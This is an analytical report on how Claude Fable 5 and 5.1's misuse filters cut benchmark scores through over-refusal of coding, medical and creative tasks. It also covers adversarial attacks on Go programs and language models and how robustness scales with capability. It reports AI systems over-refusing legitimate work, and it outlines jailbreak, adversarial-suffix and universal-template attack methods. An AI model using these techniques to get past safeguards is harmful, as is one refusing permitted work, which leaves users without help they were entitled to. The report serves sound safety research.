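| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Legal Research Bench, Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Fable 5's filters were active for both of its scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The higher score, 93.18%, includes Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that Fable 5 refused, so it is not Fable 5's score without filters. Vals AI got the lower score by counting every refusal as a wrong answer.

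The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly by itself, so the filters blocked at least 37.6% and at most 44.4% of the questions. Fable 5 got at least 89% of the rest right. Users without the fallback got no answer to more than a third of the test. The fallback raised the score to 93.2%, so the filters lowered it by at most 6.8 points, even if an unfiltered Fable 5 would have answered everything correctly.

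On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the filters diverted a share $d$ of the tasks, then:

$$22.8\,(1-d)+17.6\,d=22.0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\frac{0.8}{5.2}\approx 15\%$$

The Batch also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but diverting that many would have lowered the overall pass rate to 21.0%. Rounding can't explain a discrepancy this large, so the two figures may measure different things.

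The 22.8% and 17.6% pass rates come from different tasks, so the 5.2-point gap between them doesn't measure the filters' effect. The diverted tasks were largely scientific and could have been harder or easier than the others. The system also switched models partway through a task, so Fable 5 may have done some of the work on the diverted tasks. To isolate that effect, testers would have to run the same tasks with the filters off, which Anthropic didn't let the public do.

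OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seems to have passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 24.0% of all tasks, which is some evidence that the diverted tasks were about as hard as the rest. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the filters lowered its overall pass rate by 0.8 points. If it would have passed 40% of them, the filters lowered it by about 3.4 points.

### The July filter and software work

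On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

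Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the difference by repeating tests the company ran in June. On its software engineering test, Fable 5's score fell by about ten points to 54.8%, which was still 9.5 points above Opus 4.8. Nearly all of the drop came from debugging with data from running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks connecting software systems, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On a separate test of legal, banking and consulting work, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 in June.

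This comparison is more informative than the one from Agents' Last Exam because it uses the same tests before and after the change. Anthropic could still have changed something else during the suspension. But the loss is in debugging, where Anthropic had said false positives would increase, so the new classifier is the most likely cause.

It is less clear how much security users got for those ten points. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker stopped by the new classifier could use one of those models instead. But Anthropic developed the classifier with the government while the export controls were in force, and without it users might have gone longer with no access to Fable 5.

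Before the July change, the security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. But in October, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tested models on predicting how software, games and other environments would respond to an action, and Fable 5 refused 1,309 of 1,632 tasks. Nearly all refusals in the study came from Anthropic's cybersecurity filters. With refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 passed 7.29% of tasks, compared with 20.04% for Opus 4.8. A developer without a fallback would have done better on these tasks with Opus 4.8, even though it is the weaker model.

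The tasks in the two studies were too different to show how much of the change came from the July classifier. But they show that a task's subject doesn't reliably predict whether the filters will block it. *GlobeBench* was mostly not about security. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well models design interactive stories, Fable 5 rejected four creative-writing prompts as dangerous cybersecurity content, although they weren't about security either.

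### Biology before and after August

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions. On six of them, the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. On MedQA, which is modelled on US medical licensing exams, it refused 222 of 1,273. It got 79.7% of all the MedQA questions right, compared with 95.0% for Opus 4.8. Of the questions it didn't refuse, it got 96.6% right. Most of the 258 questions it refused or got wrong were not especially hard, since three other models all answered 215 of them correctly.

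Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that Opus 4.8 never answered the refused questions, and that the filters blocked ordinary medicine. Anthropic's policies appear to explain both. API users had to turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8 themselves, and Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. If Opus 4.8 had answered the 222 refused questions with its usual accuracy, the combined score would have been about 96.3%, so the filters would have barely lowered the score on this test.

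The fallback may be a poorer substitute on harder problems. In RareBench, models diagnose rare diseases from lists of symptoms, and Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases. Opus 4.8's first suggestion was right 27.4% of the time. When the researchers asked about the refused cases in more neutral terms, Fable 5 answered only 104 of 1,115, but its first suggestion was right in 39.4% of those. The 104 cases weren't a random sample, so the 12-point difference is only a rough guide to what users were missing.

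On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules that separate harmless from dangerous biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 can now answer far more everyday questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), and Anthropic says that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

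The 85% reduction may have come from a more accurate classifier, a smaller safety margin or both. In its post, Anthropic doesn't separate these effects or report how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so readers can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

### False positives on Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, didn't consistently have fewer false positives than Fable 5. On *GlobeBench*, it had 668 refusals, about half as many as Fable 5. But on the puzzles in *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hide a question inside a story, the filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Fable 5.1 and 206 of 600 by Fable 5. Fable 5.1 did very well on the 14 it could answer. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench needed help from a fallback model.

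Some of these blocks depended on details unrelated to danger. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Fable 5.1 refused on cybersecurity grounds 44% of requests containing a list of 40 digits separated by spaces, but none when the same digits had no spaces. None of the study's follow-up tests in November produced a refusal, so Anthropic may have adjusted the filter by then.

When LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1, most refusals on several of its benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis. In a typical case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback so that users don't lose this progress.

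### Was the loss worth it?

Critics objected to the false positives and to Anthropic's control over who could use the full model. One critic, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific and technological progress. The loss to biology could be large, since Anthropic said that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. The filters mattered much less to users in other fields. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable 5 outperformed nearly every other public model he had used by a considerable margin.

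Anthropic's main argument is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and it cites US intelligence reports that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. It also says that dangerous work can be hard to distinguish from legitimate research. For example, researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad filter was to delay the model's release for everyone by weeks or months.

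This argument is much stronger for virology than for basic biology or debugging. A filter prevents harm only if it blocks something an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Any widely available model can explain what protein is, and several could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. For advanced virology, Anthropic's case depends on its own assessment of what Fable 5 can do. If that assessment is right, even a small chance of helping someone make a weapon could justify blocking many legitimate researchers.

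Strict filters can also block legitimate security work and help attackers. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes how attackers can write text that makes AI security tools refuse to examine a malicious file.

One way to reduce the losses is to verify users. Anthropic has introduced a programme that gives verified life-science professionals access to several of its models with more permissive biology filters. Verified users are less likely to be attackers, so it can be reasonable to answer a verified virologist's question but block the same question from an anonymous user. The programme doesn't help researchers who can't get verified, and it relies on Anthropic to verify the right people.

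On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, Anthropic had released a model early with very broad filters instead of waiting for more precise ones. This time it is waiting, so the public can't use its newest models at all, even for subjects that the filters would never have blocked.

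## Do more capable models become more robust?

More capable models are often somewhat harder to attack, but the tendency is weak and has many exceptions. Programs that play Go far better than any human still lose to a strategy that amateurs can beat. Among language models, increasing size has improved robustness more reliably when developers also trained the model against attacks. Defending a more capable model also matters more, because it gives better answers to an attacker who gets through.

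### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program that always played the best move would be as strong as possible and impossible to trick. Go therefore lacks the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their invented task. Attackers also have few options, since they can only place a stone or pass.

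KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, the number of steps it takes. Recent versions play better than the best humans with only 64 visits per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker practised against a fixed copy and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the weights. Its first successful strategy was to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and the attacker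 needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers blocked this strategy with a fixed rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer change the result. In 1,000-game matches against the original, the version with the rule won 456 games without search and 461 with 2,048 visits. Unless dozens of games were draws, even this simple defence probably made KataGo slightly weaker, although Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong. Equal players would win about 500 games each, and a shortfall of 44 is 2.8 times the standard error.

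They then trained an attacker against the version with the rule, and it found a different strategy. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% at ten million.

The attacking program loses to amateurs and beats KataGo only because KataGo evaluates these rings wrongly. It also beat other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to use its strategy. The strategy resembles a universal jailbreak more than a fixed trigger, because it works in most games but the exact moves depend on what the opponent does.

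### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each one. The first defence was already part of KataGo. Since December 2022, its developer has started a small share of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions based on the encircling attack. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but retraining the attacker against the defended program brought it back up to 92%. The retraining took 8% as much computing power as the defence, and the attacker's new strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

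Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then stop it from recapturing. After KataGo's developer added examples of this trick and of a newer encircling attack to the training, the trick's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the encircling attack's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an attacker again, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

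The second defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained the program against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The final program won the great majority of its games against every attacker it had practised against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.

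For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, which might make large rings hard to recognise. They trained a transformer to play at the level of top professionals, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games. That attacker had used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer itself. Still, even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

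The table shows how often attackers won at three levels of search. Dashes mark settings that the table omits.

| Program | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original encircling attack | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained encircling attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained in the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
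| After nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Retrained encircling attack | – | – | 78% |

An amateur can nearly always defend against the encircling attack by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. The size of the ring and the arrangement of the stones inside it make little difference to a human. The defended programs dealt well with the shapes they had trained on but not with new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only against opponents like itself gains little from exploring such positions.

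### What the Go defence did to ordinary play

The nine rounds of training also made the program weaker at normal Go. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it has an Elo rating of 5,017 at 4,096 visits, 107 points below the version they started with. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win:

$$P(\text{stronger player wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-107/400}}\approx 65\%$$

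The undefended version won 66% of its games against the defended one. The defended version was still about 1,100 points above the highest human rating on record, so human opponents would probably not notice the difference.

The researchers had expected some loss of ordinary strength and were more willing to accept it than KataGo's developer. In early experiments, they varied how much of the training data came from games against the attacker. At 20% or more, the program often became much weaker against its former self, and at 5% or less, it improved more slowly against the attacker. They settled on about 10% as a compromise between faster progress against the attack and keeping ordinary strength.

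The defence may not have caused the whole loss of 107 points. Tseng and colleagues didn't train a control that got the same amount of extra practice but played only against itself. They also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training to simplify their work. Further training can itself make a program weaker. When they tried it at KataGo's default learning rate, strength dropped sharply at first, so they used a rate one tenth as high.

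KataGo's developer used attack positions in a much smaller share of practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, and the program kept improving. At 64 visits, the May 2024 version was about 16 points stronger than the December 2023 version. But its ordinary training also continued throughout, and it might have improved more without the defence.

### Does size protect language models?

Go programs differ from language models, so the question needs testing on both. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes from two families. The Pythia models, which all learned from the same text, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights). The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

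Howe and colleagues trained the models as classifiers on up to six tasks, including detecting spam, sorting film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. The attacker then added tokens to the end of each text. The strongest attack was input-specific, using a gradient-guided search to choose ten tokens for each text. The researchers measured attack success only on texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, small models would have looked less robust just because they made more mistakes.

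Without training against attacks, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmful conversations but not on spam.

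The pattern was clearer when the researchers tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests. Each version resisted the attack better than the next smallest. The developer had already trained these versions for safety, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from such training.

Their next experiment supports this. They put the classifiers through rounds of adversarial training, adding 200 newly attacked texts each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, so they needed fewer examples. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and larger models needed more computation in total than small ones.

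Larger models also generalized better to a slightly different attack. After training against attacks that added tokens to the end of a text, large models resisted most attacks that inserted them 90% of the way through, while some small models improved little. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start, where many universal triggers go, including the SNLI words that Wallace and colleagues found.

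### Attack and defence with growing computing power

Developers and attackers can both spend more on computation, so Howe and colleagues compared what each gets for it. Let $D$ be the computation a developer spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the relationship was roughly:

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

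Suppose, for illustration, that $s=0.5$. If the developer quadruples $D$, the attacker needs only twice as much computation to succeed as often as before. An attacker who also quadruples their computation will therefore succeed more often. Howe and colleagues found $s<1$ at every size they tested, so attackers gained an advantage when both sides increased their computation by the same factor.

However, for the same amount of computation spent on adversarial training, larger models tended to take more computation to attack than smaller ones. If this trend continued as models grew, attacking a model could eventually take more computation than defending it. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment had about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

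The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to run a new attack for every text, whereas the developer does adversarial training only once. An attacker can reuse a universal trigger across texts, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder such triggers are to find on larger models.

### Comparing models from different developers

Studies of finished chat models give a less certain answer, because the models differ in safety training as well as size. Niloy and Rahaman tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 attack prompts each. Attacks tended to succeed less often on the larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model was safer than every smaller one, and 0 would mean no relationship.

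They conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, because the correlation wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.12$). But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The data are consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong tendency for larger models to be safer. Larger models weren't always safer, since attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral-7B and 30.8% of the time on a Llama model less than half its size. These rates come from an automatic judge that the researchers haven't yet checked against human labels, and most of the answers it counted as harmful were only partly harmful.

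*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a study of much larger models, found almost no relationship between model size and robustness. It tested ten leading models from eight developers, using attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Attack success ranged from 42% to 100%, and its rank correlation with the number of parameters was −0.12. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

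Size is only a rough measure of capability, since a new small model can outperform an older large one. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to attack 22 leading models acting as agents, which can use tools and take actions for a user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 made a model break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour.

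More capable models in the competition tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not proportionally more robust. Many successful attacks were close to universal. One template, with only the forbidden task changed, worked on 58% of behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

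*AgentPerturb* (2026) found a similarly weak trend when it disturbed the interactions of ten AI agents in a controlled way. It measured each agent's drop in score relative to its undisturbed score, so that a weak agent wouldn't look robust just because its score had less room to fall. More capable agents tended to have smaller relative drops, but those of two DeepSeek models only one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold on one benchmark. The ten agents also ranked very differently on the two benchmarks, so an agent that is robust at one kind of work may not be robust at another.

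Newer versions of a model aren't always more robust, either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with the same two types of automated attack, which succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on the more capable Fable 5, and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Changes to Anthropic's filters could explain some of the differences.

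The most positive result comes from a different kind of attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 language models a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, some of them with the wrong label. Models with greater capacity generally tolerated more wrong labels, though in one comparison a model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Models that scored below 70% on the task with correct labels had almost no robustness.

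### Does more thinking time help?

A reasoning model can also become more capable by spending longer on each answer. Its weights don't change, so any gain in robustness takes more time and computation but doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, although the researchers hadn't trained the models on those attacks. There were important exceptions, including attacks designed for reasoning models.

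Later studies found that extended reasoning improved robustness by very different amounts. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, it made one model substantially harder to attack. In the agent competition, it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust if the attacker can't see the intermediate steps, but found that it makes them less robust if the attacker can. A likely reason is that longer reasoning gives harmful information more chances to appear in the steps, even if the final answer is a refusal. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the steps doesn't completely solve the problem, because attackers may be able to extract them.

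Letting a Go program search longer before each move gave equally uneven protection. Raising the search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, but another attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Extra search helps only if the program's network evaluates the positions the search reaches well enough to detect the danger in time.

### Stronger models give attackers more

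In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, disguising questions to get past filters made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, which gives defenders some protection even when an attack succeeds. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such losses shrink as models improve.

They applied 28 attacks to Claude models of increasing capability and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each attack, they kept the best result from ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. They report the relative loss:

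$$L=\frac{\text{accuracy without the attack}-\text{accuracy with it}}{\text{accuracy without the attack}}$$

On the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, the average loss over all five question sets was 33.1%, and the averages for individual sets were between 30% and 40%. On Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning time, the overall average was 7.7%, and the averages for individual sets were between 0% and 25%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and versions of it that evaded filters better did no more damage to the answers.

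The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the attacks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Attackers who need a model to carry out long projects may therefore still lose a good deal of performance. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

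A defence that stops a fixed share of attacks therefore offers less protection as the model improves. Suppose that 5% of attacks get past a filter, and that without an attack a weaker model answers 60% of an attacker's questions correctly and a stronger one 90%. These numbers are invented, but the losses are the averages that Zhu and colleagues measured. The share of all attempts that produce a correct answer is:

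$$\text{weaker: } 0.05\times 0.60\times(1-0.331)\approx 2.0\%$$

$$\text{stronger: } 0.05\times 0.90\times(1-0.077)\approx 4.2\%$$

To bring the stronger model's figure back down to 2%, the filter would have to let through only about 2.4% of attacks, half as many as before. The stronger model's answers may also be more dangerous, since it can answer questions that a weaker one can't.

Greater capability can therefore make a defence more inconvenient for users, even if the model itself loses no capability. Greater potential harm justifies a wider safety margin, as with Fable 5. If answering a harmful request becomes twice as damaging, a filter that blocked any request with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful should now block any with at least about a 1 in 2,000 chance. The filter will then block more harmless requests unless it also gets better at distinguishing them from harmful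 ones, as Sharma and colleagues' larger classifiers did.

### Three different claims

More capable models may be more robust, they may be easier to make robust, and making a model robust may lower its capability. All three can be true at once, so comparing models can't show what a defence does to any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gets 60% of ordinary tasks right and 30% under attack, while a large one gets 80% and 50%. The large model is both more capable and more robust. A defence could still make it more robust and less capable, raising its score under attack to 70% but lowering its ordinary score to 77%.

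More capable models tend to be more robust, but only loosely, and in Go the opposite can happen. When Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer at successive stages of its training, later versions played better but lost more often to the encircling attack. A smaller convolutional network showed the same pattern. Ordinary training, which didn't include the attack, made both networks stronger without removing the weakness.

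A different way of making a Go network stronger did reduce its vulnerability. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers so that the network could take in both small areas and the whole board. This raised its win rate against a set of KataGo versions from 53.6% to 60.9%, and lowered the measured probability of a successful encircling attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested the attack using positions from 24 existing games, not an attacker trained against the new network, so the improvement might not hold against such an attacker. But the result suggests that greater capability improves robustness when it comes from fixing the weakness that attackers exploit.

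**More capable models need fewer examples to become robust.** Howe and colleagues' results support this, but they don't support the claim that more capable models also need less computation. In Go, most of the computation went into finding attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the defended program took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 1.3% of what KataGo's original training had taken. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much. A more capable model that learned faster from each attack would save little computation if finding the attacks still took that much. Faster ways of finding them, such as Xhonneux and colleagues' attacks on embeddings, could save far more.

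The evidence on whether robustness lowers capability differs between tasks. The nine-round defence came with a loss of 107 Elo points, whereas Howe and colleagues' classifiers usually kept or improved their accuracy on clean texts during adversarial training. Their test used only 500 clean texts, probably too few to reliably detect a drop of one or two percentage points. Many of the tasks were also easy, with accuracy above 95% for the larger models, so a difference would be hard to see.

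The loss in Go can't be inherent to the game, so it must come from the network's limits or its training. A larger network or a better training method might avoid it. Neither study shows whether the loss would shrink as general-purpose models grow, because each Go program plays only one game and each classifier does only one task. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same defence to chat models of several sizes and measure how much capability each model loses across many kinds of tasks.
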